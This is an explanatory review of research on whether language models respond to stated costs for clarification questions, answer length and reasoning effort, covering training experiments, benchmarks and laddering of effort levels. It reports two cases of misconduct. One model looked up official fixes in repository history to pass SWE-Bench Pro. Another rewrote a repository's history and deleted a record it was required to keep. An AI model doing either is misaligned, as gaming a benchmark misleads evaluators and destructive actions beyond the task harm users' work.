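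Because of these mistakes, the model also gains nothing overall from asking questions. At α = 20, the best policy asks four questions, and each adds 30 points after its cost. The model loses 10 points on each of prompts 1 to 3 and gains 30 on prompt 5, for a total of zero.

### The prompt-level scores

| Data | Method | Question cost: recall | Precision | F1 | Word cost: recall | Precision | F1 |
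|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Prompted, untrained | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| AmbigQA | Prompted to estimate rewards first | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| AmbigQA | Trained on costs | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| PACIFIC | Prompted, untrained | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| PACIFIC | Prompted to estimate rewards first | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
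| PACIFIC | Trained on costs | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Training clearly helps the model respond to the question cost, especially on PACIFIC. But on AmbigQA, about half of the changes the trained model makes are wrong, and it makes fewer than half of the changes it should. These scores are for α = 0 and α = 20, which the model met constantly in training, so they give little support to any claim that it responds correctly to new values.

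The trained model responds much worse to changes in the word cost, β. When β rises from 0.1 to 5 on AmbigQA, the model makes the right change on only 9% of the prompts that need one, no more than the untrained model that estimates rewards first. Berant and colleagues suggest that the original model wrote better clarification questions than lists, so training had better examples to reinforce for asking than for listing.

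The scoring method probably also accounts for some of the low recall. If the 29% of conversations with a list at β = 0.1 were spread evenly over the prompts, a list would never be the most frequent reply to any of them, and the rate could fall to 9% without the program recording any change. The program can also record changes when the overall rate hardly moves. The untrained model that estimates rewards asks about equally often at every α on AmbigQA, yet its F1 for the question cost is 0.34. A small shift can change which reply is most frequent on a prompt, and questions added on some prompts can cancel out those dropped on others.

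Even a perfect policy would score below 1, because the program has to estimate which action is optimal. If an action leads to a fully correct answer half the time and a fully wrong one otherwise, an average over 64 conversations has a standard error of about 6 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 9. A question that really gains 15 points would then appear to gain more than 20 over a quarter of the time. The problem is worse at α = 0, where a question that makes no difference would look worth asking about half the time. The scores also count a mistake that loses one point as heavily as one that loses 40. They are good evidence that training improved individual choices, but they aren't the percentage of choices that are right.

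### Values between the trained ones

To test untrained values, Berant and colleagues varied α with β fixed at 5, and varied β with α fixed at 20. On both datasets, the model asked less as α rose and listed less as β rose. Its rates changed smoothly, and those at the new values were between those at the neighbouring trained values. Answer length followed a similar pattern. The assistant had evidently learned something more general than three separate behaviours, but this is evidence only about values between the trained ones.

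The evidence is also limited because the experiment measured how often the model took each action at the new values, not the reward it earned. Suppose asking gains 5 points on half of all prompts and 15 on the other half, and α is the cost of asking. The best policy always asks at α = 2 and never asks at α = 20. At α = 10, it asks only on the second half, for an average net gain of 2.5 points per prompt. A model that blends its two trained behaviours might instead ask half the time on every prompt. It would ask at the right overall rate, but its average net gain would be zero.

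Holding the other cost high also makes the choice easier. At β = 5, a 15-word list loses 75 points, so the model mostly has to choose between asking and guessing. The choice is harder when all three replies have similar scores. At β = 0.7, the best reply to the Harry Potter question changes from asking to listing when α passes 9.8. The model never faces this choice with β fixed at 5, but testing it at β = 0.7 with α = 8 and α = 12 would show whether it switches correctly.

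Some intermediate values were also not completely new to the model, because the assistant's instructions include worked examples at α and β values of 0.1, 1 and 10. Training never rewarded a conversation at α = 10, but the instructions included an example of what to do at that value.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* makes a similar claim for reasoning effort. The model was trained on a limited number of effort levels on a scale from 1 to 100, and the paper reports that values in between produce intermediate behaviour, at least within a certain range. Its evidence is that responses grew longer as effort rose from 25 to 100. But the paper doesn't list the trained levels, so trained values can't be compared with untrained ones.

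The results go no lower than effort 25, although the system prompt accepts any number down to 1. The penalty formula doesn't determine how the model behaves below 25, because DeepSeek applies it only during training. After that, the model has only the short instruction in its prompt. If 25 was the lowest level used in training, the model has to extrapolate to effort 5.

A developer can avoid relying on interpolation by sampling many more values during training. Aggarwal and Welleck drew L1's token targets uniformly from 100 to 4,000. They trained on 128 prompts per step for 700 steps, an average of about 23 prompts for every whole number in the range. They tested length control by requesting between 512 and 3,600 tokens, so none of the requested lengths was really new.

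### Can stronger models do this without training?

If a capable model could follow a stated cost from the instructions alone, it wouldn't matter which costs appeared in training. Berant and colleagues tested this on AmbigQA with two Gemini models from 2025:

| Model | Asks at α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 | Lists at β = 0.1 | β = 0.7 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% | 24% | 22% | 25% |
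| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% | 67% | 65% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% | 29% | 15% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asks questions twice as often when the penalty for asking is high as when there is none, and it does not adjust to the penalty on words. Gemini 3 Flash adjusts in the right direction to both penalties, but it still lists answers in 58% of conversations when each word loses 5 points. On ambiguous questions, its answers are the most accurate of the three models, with an F1 of 30.6 out of 100 against 19.9 for the trained Gemma. But its average reward is −19.9, compared with 6.6 for Gemma, because it loses about 50 points per conversation for its questions and words.

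A model that responds better to α isn't always the better choice. On unambiguous questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gets a reward of 51.8 and the trained Gemma gets 31.4, because Gemini has more knowledge. (Gemma's figure is from the paper's main results, since the paper's Gemini comparison seems to misprint it.) On these numbers, if more than about 52% of users' questions were unambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Flash would get the higher reward overall despite responding to α in the wrong direction.

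Newer models have the same problem. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions that they could answer themselves or pass to an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point either way, but consulting the expert incurred a fixed fee and a waiting cost. At the highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer scored −0.5 or less, while a wrong answer from the model itself scored 0. Answering without the expert was therefore always better, however unsure the model was, so poor confidence estimates can't explain why models still sought help.

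In the main experiment, seven open models still consulted the expert on between 21% and 94% of questions at that cost. A wider test covered 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. For 28 of the 46, the consultation rate was above 5% even at the lower end of its confidence interval, and for 16 it was above 50%. Many models evidently consult the expert even when the cost should rule it out, but the rates vary widely and not all models do this.

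Raising the waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 points changed behavior in the wrong direction in four of the seven models, increasing consultation by 12 to 14 percentage points. Adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points deducted, also increased consultation in five of them, by up to 23 percentage points. Perhaps any extra sentence about the expert makes consulting more likely, whatever number it contains. This might also partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash asks more as α rises, though less plausibly, because its prompt includes α at every setting.

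The seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but when given accuracies and costs, they chose the action with the higher expected score in only 59% to 69% of cases. When You and colleagues supplied both expected scores, that share rose to between 83% and 99.7%, so the errors came mostly from combining accuracy and cost into a score. But in three models tested on real science questions, adding the scores to the prompt reduced the accuracy of the models' own answers by 6 to 36 percentage points under the original setting.

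Tests of robots and of token budgets give similar results. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) evaluates six models that must choose between acting and asking a person for help. None of the models adjusted properly as the stated cost of a question rose from 1 to 10. Three of them (Qwen, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano) asked every time, and a Llama model asked in only 19% to 29% of episodes, even when the cost was low and asking was best. InternVL3 correctly asked less often as the cost rose, but its rate fell only from 97% to 77%, and it should have stopped asking once the cost passed the break-even point.

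In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when prompted to use 256, and 735 when prompted to use 1,024. Quadrupling the requested length raised token use by only 70% and left accuracy about the same. The model responded to the request, but the problem largely determined how long it reasoned.

### Higher costs and new combinations

You et al. also trained three small open models to make these decisions. On new questions within the training range, training reduced regret (the average loss compared with the best choice) by 59% to 87%. Regret also fell for all three models, by 0.03 to 0.16 points per question, at combinations of expert accuracy and cost that training hadn't included.

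At higher waiting costs, of 0.4 to 0.7 points, regret fell by 0.07 to 0.20 points in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B and rose by 0.03 to 0.10 in SmolLM3-3B. The decreases are weak evidence that the models learned to respond to cost, because regret also fell in two control versions of Qwen3-4B, by 0.22 and 0.19. The first control was trained with a single waiting cost, and the second with the cost and accuracy conditions rotated among the examples, so neither had a good opportunity to learn how a change in waiting cost should affect its decision.

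At high costs, the best choice is nearly always to answer without help, so any training that makes a model consult less improves its score there, even if the model hasn't learned to compare costs. To distinguish the two, another test applied the deduction to answering independently instead of consulting, or only to wrong independent answers. The models should then have consulted more. The controls' regret rose by 0.15 and 0.10, while the real training reduced SmolLM3-3B's regret by about 0.2. Yet SmolLM3-3B was the only model that got worse at high waiting costs, so generalising to a larger cost and generalising to a cost on the opposite action seem to be separate abilities.

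Training also made the models less consistent on new combinations of accuracy and cost. An expert who is right 80% of the time at a cost of 0.1 has the same expected score, 0.7, as one who is right 90% of the time at a cost of 0.2, so a model should treat them alike. You et al. measured how often decisions differed across such matched conditions, and found that inconsistency rose from 0.05–0.10 before training to 0.11–0.31 after it. This is probably because the untrained models barely responded to either number, while training made them respond to both, but in the wrong proportion. The controls, which hardly changed their decisions between conditions, had inconsistency below 0.01, so this measure is useful only alongside regret.

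*ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to divide 1,024 tokens among three problems, then tests it on sets of four and five problems with budgets of 1,024 and 1,536 tokens. The model beat a baseline built from the same underlying model in every case. The larger budget requires little extrapolation, because it allows 384 tokens per problem for four problems and 307 for five, close to the 341 in training. The model's success on five problems in 1,024 tokens is more impressive, because that leaves only 205 tokens each. But the model trained with only one budget, so it never had to change its behaviour in response to a different stated number. Its good results may come from dividing tokens sensibly among problems, which is valuable but isn't the same as following a budget.

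Work on several rewards at once often rules out extrapolation by definition. In *One Model for All* (2026), users give the objectives nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The paper argues that every valid set of weights lies within the range of its training data, so a test on "unseen preferences" is a test of interpolation. This holds only if training includes the extremes, where one objective has all the weight. If training covered weights on accuracy from 0.2 to 0.8, a valid weight of 0.05 would be outside the range.

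Rewriting costs as weights doesn't make high costs easier to handle either. By the conversion given earlier, a weight of 0.1 on accuracy means a cost of 9 per unit of length, and a weight of 0.01 means a cost of 99. All costs above 9 therefore correspond to weights between 0 and 0.1, where a small error in how the model treats the weight becomes a large error in the cost.

An ordinary program can handle any cost, since it only has to subtract it. In a further experiment by You and colleagues, eight models answered trivia questions or passed them to a larger model. A program that chose between the two answers by expected score earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own decisions. It did as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question. Training a model to follow the cost may be unnecessary when a developer can estimate accuracy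 and the choice is only between two sources. Replacing the model's judgement is harder when the model also has to decide what to ask and how to word a list.

### New subjects and tasks

L1 learned length control only on mathematics. Aggarwal and Welleck then asked it for the same lengths on graduate-level science questions and law-school admission tests, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The average length missed the target by about 3% on mathematics, 21% on the science and law-school questions, and 41% on MMLU. A developer who used L1's results on mathematics to predict the bill for general questions could therefore be wrong by a large margin.

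The biggest length errors on MMLU came at the highest token budgets. Questions that depend on knowing a fact mostly don't need long reasoning, so the model may have finished early, which a user would rarely mind. For L1-Exact, finishing early still violates the instruction. Accuracy on the science and law-school questions rose with the token budget much as it did on mathematics, but the relationship was weaker on MMLU. L1 therefore kept a useful trade-off between accuracy and length on new subjects, even though it controlled length less precisely.

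Training on mathematics for another 500 steps improved control on other subjects. The average error fell from 21% to 11% on the science and law-school questions and from 41% to 24% on MMLU. It stayed at about 3% on mathematics, so testing only on mathematics would have missed most of the improvement.

DeepSeek used the effort-dependent penalty to train the model on both single answers and agent tasks that run over many turns. The results in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* therefore don't test its claim that effort control learned on single answers transfers to agents. They are still useful because they show that one effort scale can work for both kinds of task.

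Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains policies to balance several rewards, have begun to study this as a separate problem. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that it is harder than generalisation with a single reward, because a policy has to make good trade-offs for many preferences in each new environment. It provides a benchmark with environments that can be varied to test this. The paper covers reinforcement learning in general, not language models, but the same design would suit language models, with new subjects replacing new environments and a full range of costs tested in each.

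### What a convincing test would measure

A good test would measure the reward at each new cost, not just how often the model asks, and compare it with the reward the model gets when the prompt states the nearest trained cost instead. Suppose a model trained with α up to 20 is tested at α = 60. If it gets the same reward when the prompt says α = 20, still scored at α = 60, then stating the new cost did not help, even if the model's behaviour looks sensible. A second copy of the model, trained at α = 60, would show how much reward was available.

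Some of the new costs should have an indisputably correct response. In Berant and colleagues' formula, accuracy can't rise by more than 100 points, so a question is never worth asking when α is above 100. Any question at α = 120 is a failure to follow the cost, regardless of the model's confidence. Negative values would be just as informative, because a model that has merely learned to ask less whenever a cost is unfamiliar would do well at 120 but badly at −10. Some programmers in Sun and colleagues' study seemed to prefer being asked, which corresponds to a negative α.

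One could test individual prompts by raising α in small steps and recording the value at which the model stops asking questions. That value should be about 30 on a prompt where a question gains 30 points, and about 70 where a question gains 70. Plotting these values against the estimated gains would distinguish a model that compares α with the gain from one that asks less on every prompt alike. Estimating the gains well would take far more than 64 conversations per action, at least on prompts where the answers vary a lot.

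The experimenters should then repeat the same measurements on combinations of α and β, and on subjects, that were left out of training. On new subjects, they should also include the true gain from a question in the prompt in some runs. If the model chooses badly without this information but correctly with it, it was misjudging how much a question would help. If it still chooses badly, it hasn't learned how to use the cost.

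## Do the effort settings of deployed models work as controls?

Users of commercial models usually control this trade-off by choosing a named level of reasoning effort, such as "low" or "high". They can rarely specify how heavily to penalize each word or question. An effort setting is a useful control only if it changes how much the model writes, the extra text makes answers more accurate, and users can predict both effects well enough to pick a level. A setting can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

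### What users can set

The levels differ from model to model. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, a study led by researchers at Together AI (a company that runs open models for customers) and Johns Hopkins University, tested these:

| Model | Levels tested |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (OpenAI) | none, low, medium, high, xhigh |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | none, low, medium, high, xhigh |
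| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | none, low, medium, high, max |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | none, low, high, max |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | low, high, max |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | none, high, max |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models also have a "max" level, which the researchers left out because it was too expensive. "High" is the second-highest level they tested on GPT-5.6 Sol, but on GLM-5.2 it is the lowest level at which the model reasons.

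Developers also create effort levels in different ways. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow an effort word in the system prompt. Moonshot AI penalised Kimi K3 in training for exceeding a per-problem token budget. Thinking Machines Lab gave Inkling a continuous effort value with a matching penalty per token, much as DeepSeek did with V4.1 Flash.

According to Anthropic's documentation, effort also affects how much an agent plans and how many tools it calls. On Claude Sonnet 5, "none" turns reasoning off, while the other levels let the model decide when to reason. The setting can therefore change both how often and how long a model reasons. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 chose between options by replying with a single letter. At maximum effort, it visibly reasoned in only 21.8% of its responses, and the effort level did not change the pattern of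 its choices.

An effort setting differs from a token limit, which can cut off a response before the model has finished reasoning. It also differs from a setting for the length of the visible answer, such as the "verbosity" setting OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025. Someone who wants careful reasoning followed by a one-line reply can use both the effort and verbosity settings, or set the effort and ask for a short reply in the prompt.

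### Does the setting change length?

The effort setting may do almost nothing on easy problems. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgments about causes. On arithmetic, both models used about as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low. The gap between effort levels was larger on some of the longer logic tasks, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. At every effort level, average reasoning length on each kind of task had a correlation of about 0.89 with the time people took.

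Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting limits the length of a response, and that training has already determined how many tokens the model uses below that limit. This would explain the arithmetic results, since simple sums take far fewer tokens than the limit allows. A penalty per token would also explain them, because once more reasoning no longer improves accuracy on a sum, the model should stop whatever the size of the penalty. Harder problems would distinguish the two explanations, because a limit shortens only the longest responses, while a penalty shortens nearly all of them.

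The setting has much larger effects on agents. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* compares costs on tasks that a model solved at every level. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost of these tasks by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix real problems in software repositories, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Across all models and benchmarks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

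The researchers call this overspending, which is a little too strong. They ran each agent task only once per level, so the model may fail half the time on a task it happened to solve at low effort. Some of the extra money may have made success more reliable. Still, the models clearly didn't return to their cheaper methods when a task was easy.

Turning reasoning off can cost more than setting it to low. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, apparently because it replaced thinking with trial and error. The runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as those at low effort.

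At the top of the scale, it is uncertain whether raising the effort setting will increase or decrease cost and accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost less at max than at high on one version of SWE-Bench Pro. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared high and max effort for three open models on video-game tasks. Max did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce the number of output tokens. The paper ran the high setting only once and does not present this as a controlled comparison.

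### Does the extra length raise accuracy?

On average it does. The table gives accuracy at the lowest effort level that uses reasoning and at the highest level tested. The last column is for a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro.

| Model | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
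| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 → 97.3 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.3 → 90.7 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 54.5 → 43.2 |
| Inkling | 77.7 → 94.3 | 31.5 → 37.1 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3 → 95.3 | 56.2 → 69.7 | 54.5 → 72.7 |

The average gain is about 13 points on AIME and between 8 and 9 on each set of agent tasks. Gains on the fourth benchmark, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, range from 2 points for Sol to 23 for Inkling. The agent results for any one model are much less certain, because SWE-Bench Pro had only 44 tasks and Terminal-Bench 89. The SWE-Bench Pro scoring also counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure, which puts high effort at a disadvantage on expensive models.

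The repositories' history in SWE-Bench Pro could contain the official fix, which Sol looked up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's 16-point gain from higher effort disappeared, and the average gain across the eight models fell from 26 points to 8. The original benchmark therefore overstated the average benefit of higher effort about threefold, because much of the gain came from models searching harder for the official fix.

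Averages also hide tasks that a model solves at lower effort but fails at higher effort. All eight models had such tasks on Terminal-Bench. When Sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts at each of five questions that it had solved at low.

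Chance alone would produce many such reversals. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either level, it will succeed at low and fail at high 16% of the time. On 89 such tasks, there would be about 14 losses and 14 gains on average. The researchers checked this with published results from DeepSWE, which include four runs of each of its 113 software tasks at every level, and found reversals at rates comparable to chance. They argue that the losses matter anyway, because a user gets one run, not an average. But a user has to choose the level before the run, so if the chance of success is better at high effort, the possibility of an unlucky run is no reason to choose low.

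But some models seem to get worse at higher effort. In *CaveBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about physical mechanisms from images, a Gemini model's score fell from 15.5% at low effort to 8.0% at high, while the score of one of OpenAI's Sol models rose from 59.5% to 74.0% on the same 200 questions. *CaveBench* suggests that extra reasoning can bring in more details of an image without ensuring that the model interprets them correctly.

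### Why agents respond differently

When a model gives a single answer, extra effort mostly means more reasoning about the same problem. The main risks are reasoning too little or too much, since accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length in models trained to different lengths. An agent can also use extra effort to take more actions, which have their own costs and effects.

The cost grows faster than the number of actions. Each time an agent calls the model, the model has to process the history of the task so far. If every call adds h tokens to that history, n calls process roughly

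h × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens of input. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol always solved, xhigh effort raised the average number of calls from 14.7 to 28.4. The formula predicts that input costs would rise about 3.6 times, and they actually rose about 3.5 times, from $0.17 to $0.60. So an agent that takes twice as many steps can cost nearly four times as much, even if it reasons no longer at each step.

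More actions don't necessarily bring the agent closer to a solution. At high effort, agents spent more of their time checking their own work. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest effort, its average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3. Extra actions can even spoil a correct solution. When GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software repository, it passed at lower effort, but at max it rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the test required it to keep. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that accuracy is only loosely related to length in coding agents.

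Limits on steps or time can cause much bigger losses. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 computer tasks in which other agents have left wrong or outdated reports. The agent has to find out what is true, for example from a picture of a dashboard, correct the problem, and finish with steps such as releasing a shared file. It is allowed 20 actions, about twice the average number in the reference solutions.

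Lai and colleagues ran ten models at low, medium and high effort. From low to high, five improved significantly, four stayed about the same, and one got much worse. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest gain, from 13.8% to 20.8%. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0%, with most of the drop occurring between low and medium effort. Its reasoning grew from about 3,900 to 8,800 tokens per task, and the share of tasks on which it ran out of actions rose from 39% to 89%.

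Lai and colleagues attribute this to loops of reasoning that used up the model's steps. The limit counts actions, not tokens, so long reasoning alone couldn't have exhausted it. The model must also have repeated its actions, and they found it rereading files and reissuing commands. At high effort, over half of its actions read files or searched messages, and fewer than 2% wrote to a file. Doubling the limit to 40 actions raised its score only to 13.0%, about the same as its score at low effort with a limit of 20.

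The same limit probably hid a benefit of higher effort in two of the models that seemed unaffected. With a limit of 20 actions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 18.5% at both low and high effort. At high effort it ran out of actions on 25% of tasks, and its score rose to 25.0% when the limit was raised to 40. At low effort it ran out on only 1.8% of tasks, so a higher limit would probably have added little. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed a similar pattern. A user who raises the effort level but not the action limit may therefore pay for extra reasoning without getting better results.

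Raising a model's effort setting harmed only one of the ten models, even though the models that used more reasoning tokens tended to solve fewer tasks (rank correlation −0.70). Comparing different models would therefore give a misleading picture of the effect of effort. Models often reason at length when they are struggling, and they would not necessarily do better with less reasoning.

### When high effort is worth paying for

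The best evidence for effort settings comes from hard tasks. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models in Hu and Wang's study, to choose the better explanation of what had happened in each of 160 short stories. High effort raised overall accuracy only from 82.5% to 86.3%, but it raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the stories that people found hardest. The setting can therefore matter a good deal on difficult questions, even though it barely matters when the same model does arithmetic.

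More reasoning can produce large gains on long research tasks, but apparently only in models that are able to use it. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests agents that carry out scientific experiments, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse did not, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored poorly.

Low effort is sometimes close to useless on DeepSWE. The next table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task when a model gets a second attempt after a failure. "Top" means the xhigh effort setting.

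| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |

With two attempts per task, Luna, the cheapest model, almost never succeeded at low effort but solved 71% of the tasks at xhigh. That was more than Sol solved with two attempts at low effort, and it cost about a quarter as much. Someone on a tight budget might do better with a small model at high effort than with a large one at low effort, at least on tasks like these.

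### Can a user pick the right level?

Economists use the term *credence good* for something whose value buyers can't judge even after buying it, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* applies the term to reasoning effort. If an agent succeeds at xhigh effort, its user doesn't learn whether it would also have succeeded at low, and rerunning the task to find out is rarely worth the money.

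Users can't easily predict the cost either. Raising effort from low to xhigh multiplied Sol's costs on tasks that were always solved by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and by about 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. As with DeepSeek's effort levels, users can predict only the average cost for a kind of task they already know.

Letting models choose their own effort level had no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random. The researchers showed each model the task description and asked for the lowest level at which it expected to succeed. Models that misjudge the value of a clarification question also seem to misjudge how much their own reasoning helps.

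A simple method called *laddering* worked better. The agent starts at the lowest level with reasoning, and tries again at the highest only if an outside check finds that the first attempt failed. Suppose that a low-effort run costs c, a top-effort run costs C, and low effort succeeds with probability p. If costs are the same on easy and hard tasks, laddering costs c + (1 − p)C on average. This is less than always paying C when

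c < p × C

If a low-effort run costs a quarter as much as a top-effort run, trying low effort first and rerunning only the failures at top effort saves money whenever low effort succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

Laddering matched or improved the success rate of every model on every benchmark, compared with always using the highest level. The median cost saving was 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and its cost fell by 31%. But laddering raised costs on that benchmark for four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost 88% more.

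Laddering's higher success rates come partly from its second attempt, which a single run at a fixed effort level doesn't get. In the DeepSWE table, two attempts at top effort always solve more tasks than laddering. Laddering's advantage is that it gets most of those successes for much less money.

The ideal chooser picks the cheapest level that succeeds on each task. The researchers calculated its choices in hindsight from their recorded runs, and both self-selection and laddering fell short of it on Terminal-Bench. Laddering moves up only after a failed attempt, whereas the ideal chooser goes straight to the level that works. Some of this gap can't be closed, however, because the ideal chooser can also pick a level that succeeded by luck.

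The bill also leaves out the user's time. The researchers valued each hour of waiting at $33.54, the average hourly wage in the United States. Including this time raises Sol's average cost at xhigh on its always-solved SWE-Bench Pro tasks from $1.24 to $4.62. It also raises the savings from laddering for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench to 19.5%, compared with 4.8% when only the bill is counted. This valuation assumes the user does nothing else while the agent works, so it is closer to an upper estimate for anyone who can switch to another task.

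Laddering also depends on a reliable way to check the answer. A programmer may have tests that show whether a repair worked, but someone who asks a medical or legal question usually can't tell when a low-effort answer is wrong, so they wouldn't know to try again.
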